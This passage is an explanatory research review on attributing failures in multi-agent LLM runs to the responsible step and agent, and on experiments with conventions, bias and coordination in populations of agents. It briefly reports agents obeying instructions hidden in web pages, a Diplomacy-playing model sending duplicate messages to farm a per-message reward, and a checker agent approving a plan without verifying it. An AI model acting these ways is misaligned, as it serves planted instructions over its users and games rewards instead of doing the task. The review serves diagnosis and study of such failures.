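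The step-level signals in these studies mainly predict outcomes. Changing the web agent's steering direction or Jin and colleagues' features also changes what the agent does, but neither signal shows why a particular run went wrong. Prediction can still help correct failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which kind of failure is coming, so that a matching correction can move the robot before its usual policy resumes. In one task, the robot put a mug on the table instead of on a shelf, but it succeeded with the correction. The correction works from outside the model, so it can succeed even if nobody knows what caused the error.

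## Finding the step that caused a failure from recorded agent runs

An outside correction can rescue one run, but to stop the failure from recurring, a developer needs to know where it began. Probes on a model's activations can indicate that a run is going wrong, but often the developer has only the log. *Failure attribution* is the task of identifying, from the log of a failed run, the step that caused the failure and, if there were several agents, the agent responsible. These agents may be separate models or one model in different roles, such as planner, searcher and checker.

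### Definitions of the decisive step

Researchers don't agree on what makes a step responsible. The most common definition looks for the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as

$$i^* = \min\{\,i : \text{the run succeeds if step } i \text{ is corrected}\,\},$$

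where the agents are free to act differently after the correction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}.$$

Other papers allow a failure to be blamed on more than one step. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) define the cause of a failure as a set of faulty agents, each with its own set of faulty steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a task often has several valid solutions, so people with different expectations can blame different steps and all be right.

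Suppose a team of agents plans a museum visit. At step 3, the search agent wrongly reports that the museum is open on Mondays. At step 7, a checking agent whose job includes confirming opening hours approves the plan without looking them up, and the system sends it to the user. Correcting step 3 would have saved the plan, so the search agent is at fault under the first formula. But failure became inevitable only at step 7, because the checker could still have caught the mistake, which makes the checker at fault under the second formula.

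In another run, an agent has to book a nonrefundable flight and hotel. It picks the wrong date for the flight at step 4 and the wrong city for the hotel at step 9. Correcting only one of these errors still leaves the trip ruined.

| Definition | Museum visit | Trip |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction leads to success | Step 3 | None |
| Earliest step after which every continuation fails | Step 7 | Step 4 |
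| Set of faulty steps | Steps 3 and 7 | Steps 4 and 9 |

The corrections follow the OR rule in the museum run and the AND rule in the trip. Someone who tested one correction at a time would conclude that each error in the museum run was decisive and that neither error in the trip mattered.

Applying either formula also takes some human judgement. A language model nearly always has some small chance of noticing a mistake and recovering, so applying the inevitability formula literally would mean blaming the last step of almost every run. Chen, Wang and colleagues avoid this by asking which component was responsible for catching the error. The correction formula can lead to blaming the first step even when it was reasonable, because replacing it with an unusually good one could rescue many runs. Annotators therefore have to decide what counts as an error before they can identify the decisive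 one.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) released Who&When, the best-known test of failure attribution. It contains 184 logs of failed runs on research questions and web tasks. Of these, 58 are from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents, and 126 are from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task. Experts used the correction definition to choose one agent and one step for each run, discussing the logs over several rounds until they agreed.

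Agreement on such labels is far from automatic. Chen, Wang and colleagues had three experienced developers label the failed runs in their own benchmark, TraceElephant, and measured agreement before any discussion with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Agreement (alpha) was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, so even experts disagreed about steps roughly a third as much as they would have by chance. The developers also divided the runs among themselves, and the paper doesn't report how many runs had independent labels from more than one developer.

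Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a language model to find the culprit:

- **Whole log:** the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log one step at a time, decides whether the latest step is the decisive error, and stops when it says yes.
- **Halving:** the model says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

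The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Who&When, using figures compiled by Liao and colleagues. The model isn't given the right solution to the task. The last two rows are later methods.

| Method | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step | CaptainAgent, agent | CaptainAgent, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
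| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Halving | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent responsible for the failure, but none of the three prompts was useful for identifying the step. All three did worse than random guessing on the CaptainAgent runs, and on the Magentic-One runs the difference between 5.2% and 6.9% is a single log.

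### Judging steps one at a time

A model that reads a run one step at a time has to judge each step before reading its consequences. At step 3 of the museum run, the model's input doesn't yet show whether the checker will catch the mistake, so a slip that another agent later corrects looks the same as one that ruins the run.

Stopping at the first "yes" makes this worse, because every earlier step is another chance for a false alarm, just as every token is when a single token can flag a document. If the model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, it has only about a 23% chance of reaching a decisive error at step 30 without a false alarm.

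Repeatedly halving the log takes few questions, but one wrong answer discards the half that contains the error. A log of 128 steps takes seven questions, and a model that gets each right 80% of the time finds the step in $0.8^7 \approx 21\%$ of cases. The questions can also be hard to answer, because the cause may be in one half and the evidence that it was an error in the other.

A model that sees the whole log can follow a mistake to its consequences, but it has to pick one step out of as many as 130. It may choose a late, obvious symptom instead of the early cause. The ranking of the three prompts can also change. On TraceElephant, the whole-log prompt found the right step in 28.1% of runs, compared with 16.7% for the step-by-step prompt and 12.9% for the halving prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that their longer logs overloaded the model when it read them in parts.

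### Recording what each agent saw

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not the full input each one received. Suppose an agent quotes an outdated price. It may have ignored a newer price in its input, or an earlier agent may never have passed the newer price on. Its output would be the same in both cases, but a different agent would be at fault. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21% of the Who&When logs because of the missing inputs. This also casts some doubt on the labels for those runs.

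TraceElephant records the inputs too. It has 220 failed runs by Magentic-One, CaptainAgent and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. The best method without reruns let a model look up individual steps as needed. The table shows the method's results when the researchers withheld information from the model. In these tests, the model did have the correct answer to the task or the test results.

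| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper's reported 76% gain in step accuracy is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. The inputs made the larger difference, as expected if many failures begin when one agent doesn't pass information on to another. Hiding the correct answer to the task lowered step accuracy to 26%.

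In Magentic-One runs, the model identified the right step 8% of the time when the decisive error fell in the first third of the run and 52% of the time when it fell in the last third. Most of the system's decisive errors came early, in the orchestrator's plans and assignments, so the method was least accurate on the most common errors.

### Tracing how an error spreads

Liao and colleagues try to separate causes from symptoms by following the flow of information. Their method, EMFA, first uses a language model to turn the log into a graph showing which steps used the output of which earlier steps. It then works backwards from the final answer to find the steps that fed into it, and forwards again to mark where a mistake appeared, spread or disappeared. A separate search looks for loops where agents repeat an action without progress. The two searches propose up to four candidate causes, and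 a model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

Much of EMFA's accuracy comes from its two searches for suspects. The full method found the right step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 50.0% of the CaptainAgent runs. When a model instead proposed suspects directly from the log, accuracy fell to 19.0% and 29.4%. Removing the search for loops lowered accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs to 33.3% but barely changed it on the Magentic-One runs.

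EMFA's lead over earlier methods is less secure. On the Magentic-One runs, it leads CHIEF, which also builds a graph of the log, by two logs out of 58. EMFA also applies fixed rules about which agent to blame, for instance when one agent writes a bad plan and another carries it out. Some of its gain may come from these rules matching the annotators' conventions, and that part of the gain would be less useful to a developer whose conventions differ.

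Most of these scores come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they may understate what the best current models can do. But with three newer open-weight models, EMFA found the right step in about 40% of the CaptainAgent runs, ten percentage points fewer than with GPT-4o.

### Trained attribution models and planted errors

Jiang and colleagues train a small network, ASCon, for the task instead of prompting a large one. ASCon turns each step into a vector and adds information from the steps before and after it, with separate weights for the two directions. The earlier steps help show whether an action was reasonable, and the later ones show what it led to. The network then summarises each agent's steps and feeds the summary back into the vectors for those steps, so that its assessment of an action takes the agent's role into account. Replacing the two-way weights with ordinary ones lowered step accuracy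 by about five percentage points, and so did leaving out the agent summaries.

On 790 test runs from the TracerTraj collection, ASCon identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model given the whole log, was right 54.3% and 32.7% of the time. The test accepts only one agent and one step per run, although Jiang and colleagues define causes as sets.

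Without further training, ASCon's scores on Who&When fell to 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps. But when its probabilities for each agent and step were added to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt, the share of Who&When runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step rose from 22.3% to 43.5%. One possible reason is that ASCon often ranks the right step near the top, though not first, which gives the larger model a good shortlist.

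The drop from 63.3% to 20.1% may partly reflect how researchers made the training data. *AgenTracer*, the paper that introduced TracerTraj, describes labelling runs by replaying them with changes and by planting errors. When researchers plant an error, they know where it is. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, applies this idea to 12,326 runs by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro keeps only the errors that turned success into failure, so each label automatically fits the correction definition. It therefore leaves out runs like the ruined trip, which has two independent errors.

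Planted errors can also leave traces that make them easy to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a part of *Who&When Pro* in which the agent plays a text game. The planting process left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. In AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1. The classifier did better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones, so a different mix would have put one of them ahead. The audit doesn't list TracerTraj among the benchmarks with such problems. ASCon may have lost accuracy simply because Who&When contains different agent systems.

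### Finding the cause of any action

A developer may also want to know why an agent refused a request or obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,351 runs that ended in ordinary work on the user's task, an unsafe action or a refusal. Each run has one labelled main cause, such as a user's instruction, a stored memory or the result of a tool call. Some unsafe runs also have labelled chains of contributing steps.

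They tested two simple methods, which both use the probability that a language model assigns to the action $y$ given parts of the run $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ that came before it. The incremental method scores each part by how much it raises that probability when it first appears:

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid c_1, \ldots, c_i) - \log p(y \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}).$$

The leave-one-out method removes one part from the full history and measures the drop in the average log-probability of the action's tokens. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

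| Action to explain | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work on the task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The very crude rule of always choosing the part of the run immediately before the action would identify the labelled cause in 511 of the 1,349 runs tested (37.9%), slightly more often than the incremental method.

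Both methods did worse when the cause was further back in the run. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found 85.2% of the causes that came immediately before the action but only 36.8% of the earlier ones. Redundancy may explain some of this, for instance when an agent has copied a malicious instruction into its own plan. For ordinary work, where the cause is usually the user's request, leave-one-out found only 12.0% of the earlier causes, and this may be because the agent's actions had already made the task obvious.

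Language models helped produce the labels, and Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations. As with the synthetic bags, a method that disagrees with the labels may still be right.

### Feature attribution compared with reading the trace

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution methods designed for single predictions can't diagnose failures in agents. They began with classifiers that sort job adverts into IT and other jobs. When they slightly altered the input, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.86 for a simple linear model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

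They then had GPT-5 read the logs of 50 airline customer-service tasks and mark whether each run violated any of six requirements, such as choosing suitable tools or recovering from errors. The clearest warning sign was losing track of the state of the task, for instance by relying on an outdated constraint. This happened in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this problem and 73.5% of those without it. The 49% reduction in success rate that the paper highlights is the relative difference between these last two figures.

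The true difference could be considerably smaller, because these percentages correspond to only 16 runs with the problem, and it was the strongest of six signs tested. They also correspond to 31 successes among the 50 runs, while the paper elsewhere reports 28. The association doesn't show that losing track caused the failures, since harder tasks might cause both.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They trained a linear model to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP, the attribution method based on Shapley values. SHAP ranked staying on the user's goal first and keeping track of the state second, but it couldn't identify where any particular run went wrong. The researchers conclude that diagnosis requires the trace.

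That conclusion is sensible for this setup, but the comparison was one-sided because SHAP was given only six yes-or-no marks per run. The marks contained no information about individual steps, so SHAP couldn't identify a faulty one. The leave-one-out method that Chen, Sun and colleagues tested is also a form of feature attribution, and it found the labelled cause in over half of their runs because its features were parts of the run. Chaduvula and colleagues also didn't check GPT-5's diagnoses against known faulty steps, so their study doesn't show how accurately trace reading locates an error.

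### Running the counterfactual

Both formulas for the decisive step depend on what would have happened if the run had gone differently, but researchers seldom rerun the agent to find out. People labelled Who&When's failures by reading logs. In EMFA's final check, which its developers call counterfactual verification, a model predicts what a repair would have achieved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a run can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They had language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. Depending on the model, only one or three of the papers were classified as restoring a saved point in a run and letting the same agent continue.

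Chen, Wang and colleagues reran agents as a limited check. For up to three suspected steps per run, they changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected error, then watched the next three steps. This raised accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure from 30.3% to 33.3%. They stopped after three steps because randomness in later steps would make the result harder to interpret, and because many failures came from the system's design, so even a good correction might not lead to success. The check can show that an agent behaves better after a correction, but not that the run would have succeeded.

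A full test would compare two sets of reruns from the same point:

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } i \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } i \text{ unchanged}).$$

The unchanged reruns show how often the agent succeeds without a correction. If six of ten corrected reruns succeed and five of ten unchanged reruns do too, the original run may have failed by chance. Resampling experiments on written reasoning make the same comparison, but rerunning an agent also requires restoring its environment. If the agent deleted a file at step 3, removing that step from its history doesn't bring the file back.

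A restored environment can differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a language model. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 cases when 20% failed. The saved states didn't include the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed, and saving it as well removed every difference. Five copies restored from the same state always matched one another, so comparing copies wouldn't have revealed the problem. The final grades were the same even when the runs differed, and whether such differences change what a language model does is still untested.

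Comparing actual runs can also measure the damage from inherited mistakes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work. We can therefore tell that earlier work caused many later failures without having to pick out a single decisive step.

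Some failures have no single step that caused them. If no agent has the job of checking opening hours, a developer could correct the search agent's mistake in one run and see the same failure in the next. Agents can also fail as a group because of how they interact, even if none of them makes an error.

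## Experiments on groups of interacting agents

Suppose three AI agents review a software update that a company will release only if it fixes a bug and is safe to install. Agent A accepts both claims, B accepts only the first, and C accepts only the second.

| | Fixes the bug (p) | Safe to install (q) | Release (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
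| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". The company releases the update if the agents vote on the two claims and draw the conclusion from the results, but not if they vote on the release directly. The majority's views on p and q can't explain the decision not to release, because both views are reasons to release.

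List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers groups of two or more that judge at least p, q, "p and q" and its negation. It assumes that each member's judgments are complete (they accept every claim or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic, so that anyone who accepts p and q also accepts "p and q". No voting rule can guarantee the same for the group's judgments and also meet three conditions:

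- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of such members.
- **Anonymity:** swapping members changes nothing.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer on a claim depends only on the members' answers on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

A designer therefore has to give something up. Voting only on p and q and deducing the rest breaks systematicity, and letting one lead agent decide breaks anonymity. Requiring unanimity keeps all three conditions but leaves the group with no view on p or q in the example.

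The theorem shows only that contradictions are possible. If each agent independently had an equal chance of holding each of the four combinations of views on p and q, the contradiction would arise in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. The group's results are still predictable, since anyone who knows the individual votes and the rule can work them out. Prediction is harder when agents change their behaviour in response to one another.

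### How agents settle on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of LLM agents playing the *naming game*. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list, without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions but doesn't mention a larger group, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole population.

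In the main experiments, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters. The population settled on one letter with each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama). Populations of up to 200 agents did so too.

To measure individual bias, Ashery and colleagues recorded which letter agents chose before they had any history. For the letters Q and M, they collected 5,000 or 10,000 first choices per model and found no statistically significant preference. They then ran 40 populations of each model. They also started populations in full agreement on one letter and added *committed* agents, which always played the other letter. This tested how many committed agents were needed to overturn the convention.

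| Model | First choices for M | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Three of the models show a strong *collective bias*: the population favours one letter more than its members do at the start. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. A tiny initial preference that the tests missed might explain some of the other results, since even a small bias can decide the outcome in theoretical versions of the game. But such a preference can't explain the result for Llama 3, whose agents chose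 M slightly less often at first.

The number of committed agents needed ranged from none to two thirds of the population. A Llama 3.1 population that started in agreement on Q switched to M with no committed agents. The Llama 3 figures aren't directly comparable with the others because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions and their population was twice as large.

### Why the first choice doesn't reveal the outcome

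After one interaction, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched their partner's and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. The preference for M appeared only with longer histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, although an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen it 84.8% of the time.

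Averaged over the likely histories, an agent chose M with a probability of 50.8% in the first interaction, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. Each agent that chose M made M more common in other agents' histories, which led them to choose it too. Testing only first choices would have shown no preference, and testing second choices would have shown a slight preference for Q, which won none of the 40 runs.

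Testing a single agent can reveal the bias, but only if the test includes the histories that interaction produces. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) ran such tests for pairs of words in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a follow-up by largely the same team. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 histories, including the empty one. The researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word after every history, then simulated populations by looking up these probabilities. The simulations closely matched runs with the actual models.

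Knowing the response rule and how agents are paired was therefore enough to predict the group's behaviour, although someone still had to do the simulation. For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents with history $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent with history $i$ moves to history $k$ after meeting one with history $j$. Then

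$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_{i,j} x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term counts agents leaving history $k$, and the second counts agents arriving. One can often tell which word will win by checking which states of agreement are stable under this equation. If agreement is stable for both words, the winner depends on the population's starting state.

Group size also matters because a few lucky early matches can decide which word wins in a small group, while in a large group luck averages out and the response rule determines the winner. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations chose the favoured word in 62.6% of runs at the smallest size shown and in every run at the largest. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", a reversal that a test with four agents would have missed.

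Which agents are paired can also matter. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) applies the same kind of extracted rules to agents on different networks, where an agent's position limits whom it can meet.

### Retests and criticisms of the naming game

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated the game with 12 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. With 24 agents and ten names, as before, ten of the models formed conventions in most runs. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also varied widely. Among the nine models tested for this, the threshold was 20% for two, 30% for two and 40% for three, while for the other two even 40% was not enough. In a well-known experiment with people, the threshold was between 21% and 25%.

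The retest also found that showing all agents the names in the same order had made agreement easier, since a shared habit of picking names near the top would help them match. When each agent saw its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth reached agreement in two of three runs. Ashery and colleagues had already randomised the order, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

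Another criticism, which Bin Tareaf attributes to Barrie and Törnberg, is that the models may be reproducing naming-game experiments from their training data. That could explain why agents copy a successful letter, but it doesn't explain well why they settle on M rather than Q, since the published experiments give no reason to prefer either. Ashery and colleagues also found collective bias with random six-character strings, which the models are unlikely to have seen in such an experiment.

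*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) questions whether the word a population agrees on is always a convention in the usual sense. The side of the road we drive on is a convention because people could have agreed on the other side. But above a certain size, Flint and colleagues' populations settle on the same word every time they agree. Their agreement then reveals more about the model's response rule than about anything the group worked out for itself.

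### Measuring what only the group reveals

The naming game has an obvious group outcome. In other tasks, it is less clear whether agents are coordinating or merely working side by side. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests whether the state of a group predicts its future better than its members do separately. One of the measures is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

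where $V_t$ is a signal for the whole group at time $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is what agent $k$ does, and $I$ is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group signal predicts its own next value better than the members' separate predictions added together.

Three invented groups of two agents show how the score behaves. In each, the agents choose 0 or 1 every round.

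| How the agents behave | Group signal | Bits from the signal | Bits from each agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each choice looks random, but matching and differing rounds alternate | Whether the choices match | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Both play 0, then both play 1, and so on | The shared choice | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each flips a coin once and repeats the result forever | The number of 1s | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

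The first group has what Riedl calls *synergy*, information that the agents carry only jointly. The two agents' choices together perfectly predict whether the next round will match, as under the exclusive-or rule, though neither choice helps predict it on its own. The second group is perfectly coordinated but scores −1, because the formula subtracts the same information twice.

The third group has a positive score even though its agents ignore each other and its signal is a plain sum, which meets all of Wimsatt's conditions for a mere aggregate. The score is positive because an observer needs both choices to know the total. Synergy in this sense therefore doesn't require the agents to influence one another, so Riedl's comparisons with shuffled data and with simulated agents that don't coordinate are essential.

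### Riedl's guessing game

In the experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of the group or what the others had guessed. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot the target, so it helps if some agents adjust while others keep their numbers the same.

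Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in *Plain* groups received only the rules. In *Persona* groups, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In *ToM* ("theory of mind") groups, agents received personas and an instruction to consider what the others might do.

The scores and a second measure, based on pairs of agents, were above their baselines in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance if there were no effect. The strong result comes from combining hundreds of groups, so the method can support a claim about a condition, but a developer can't use it to tell whether a particular group is coordinating.

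A further test measured how well three agents together predicted the group's next error. They predicted it better than chance in ToM groups but not in Plain or Persona groups. Even in ToM groups, three agents predicted it no better than the best two of them. Riedl concludes that the instruction stabilised these groups mainly by aligning pairs of agents, rather than through patterns that appear only in larger subgroups.

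Success rates didn't differ significantly between conditions, so this coordination didn't clearly improve results. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, defend the approach and explain its limits. For two agents, the information they carry about a target $Y$ splits into four parts:

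$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}.$$

The data give only three equations for these four unknowns, so a researcher has to choose a definition of redundancy, and some of the proposed definitions rest on incompatible requirements. The answer also depends on what the researcher counts as a part, which group signal they pick and how far ahead they measure it. Riedl found synergy with two definitions of redundancy and several choices of target, which makes the finding more credible. The 2026 paper reuses the original experiment, so it isn't an independent replication.

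### Features of agents playing Diplomacy

Information measures can suggest that agents are coordinating without showing what they are doing. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked instead for readable descriptions of the agents' behaviour. They studied a language model, Qwen3-235B, as it learned Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. They used 6,400 game transcripts from two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play.

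The researchers ran the transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to turn Gemma's activations into features. The features therefore describe the text of the games, not the computation of the model that played them. The researchers looked for features whose activity in the player's messages and reasoning rose or fell during training. A language model described each feature and rated how interesting it was, and the researchers grouped similar features into *Meta-Features*. One Meta-Feature combined four features and described the player imitating Napoleon's manner and using royal titles.

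Each description became a hypothesis, such as "the player adopts an imperial persona more often late in training". To test it, the team gave a language model judge two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. A hypothesis succeeded if it significantly improved the judge's answers. The team ran the same test on hypotheses from single features and on hypotheses a language model wrote after reading summaries of the games.

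| Source of the hypotheses | Held up with the judge | Experts' average helpfulness rating | Improved people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Features | 26 of 29 | 0.85 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 0.63 | Not tested |
| Summaries of games | 3 of 14 | 0.90 | 1 of 6 |

The first column may make the features look better than they are because of how the team chose the excerpts. If a behaviour was hypothesised to increase, they picked a late excerpt in which the feature was active and an early one at random. Suppose the behaviour appears in 10% of excerpts at both stages. The late excerpt then always contains it and the early one usually doesn't, so a judge who believes the hypothesis will be right about 95% of the time even though the behaviour didn't become more common during training.

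The last two columns show that people's impressions revealed little about usefulness. Three developers of the Diplomacy system rated the hypotheses from summaries as the most helpful, but only one of the six tested helped volunteers tell late excerpts from early ones. The effects of individual hypotheses ranged from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 28. Many of these differences could be noise, because the 277 responses were spread over 18 hypotheses, or about 15 each. The test also put the summaries at a disadvantage, because they describe strategies that develop over a whole game and the volunteers saw only short excerpts.

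Yan and colleagues also added ten of the Meta-Feature hypotheses to the prompt of an untrained model as advice. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games with the advice and ten without, and report p = 0.006. That p-value is consistent with twenty games in each condition. With ten games each, the same averages and spreads would give a p-value just above 0.05, so the evidence for the improvement may be weaker than reported.

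A simple text search could confirm the most convincing finding. The player earned a small reward for each message it sent, and late in training it began sending duplicates. A feature showed that it had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Another feature, linked to the command that ends a phase of the game, distinguished the successful run from the unsuccessful one three training steps before their rewards diverged.

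These findings concern one player's habits. The analysis doesn't measure how the seven players affected one another, so it can't show why an alliance held or collapsed. For instance, a player might offer more alliances late in training, but whether that leads to peace depends on how the others respond.

### From simulated groups to deployed ones

A simulated group can disprove a general claim. The naming game shows that a group can be biased even when tests find no bias in each agent's first choice. Using a simulation to estimate how a particular deployed system will behave is much harder, because small changes to the simulation can reverse its result. When Bin Tareaf presented the agents' persona as a table instead of a sentence, Phi-3 populations went from forming a convention in 90% of runs to never forming one. With a self-interested persona, Llama 3.1 8B populations went from never forming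 a convention to always forming one.

The populations studied by Ashery and colleagues and by Flint and colleagues also consisted of copies of a single model, while a deployed group may mix models, tools and people. Agents in a deployed group usually exchange free text, which makes it much harder to extract a complete response rule. An agent that remembers five interactions has 1,365 possible histories if there are two words to choose from and about ten billion if there are ten, and in ordinary conversation the number has no practical limit. Developers of such systems can instead run the actual agents together many times, with the prompts and group size they plan to use, and count the outcomes.
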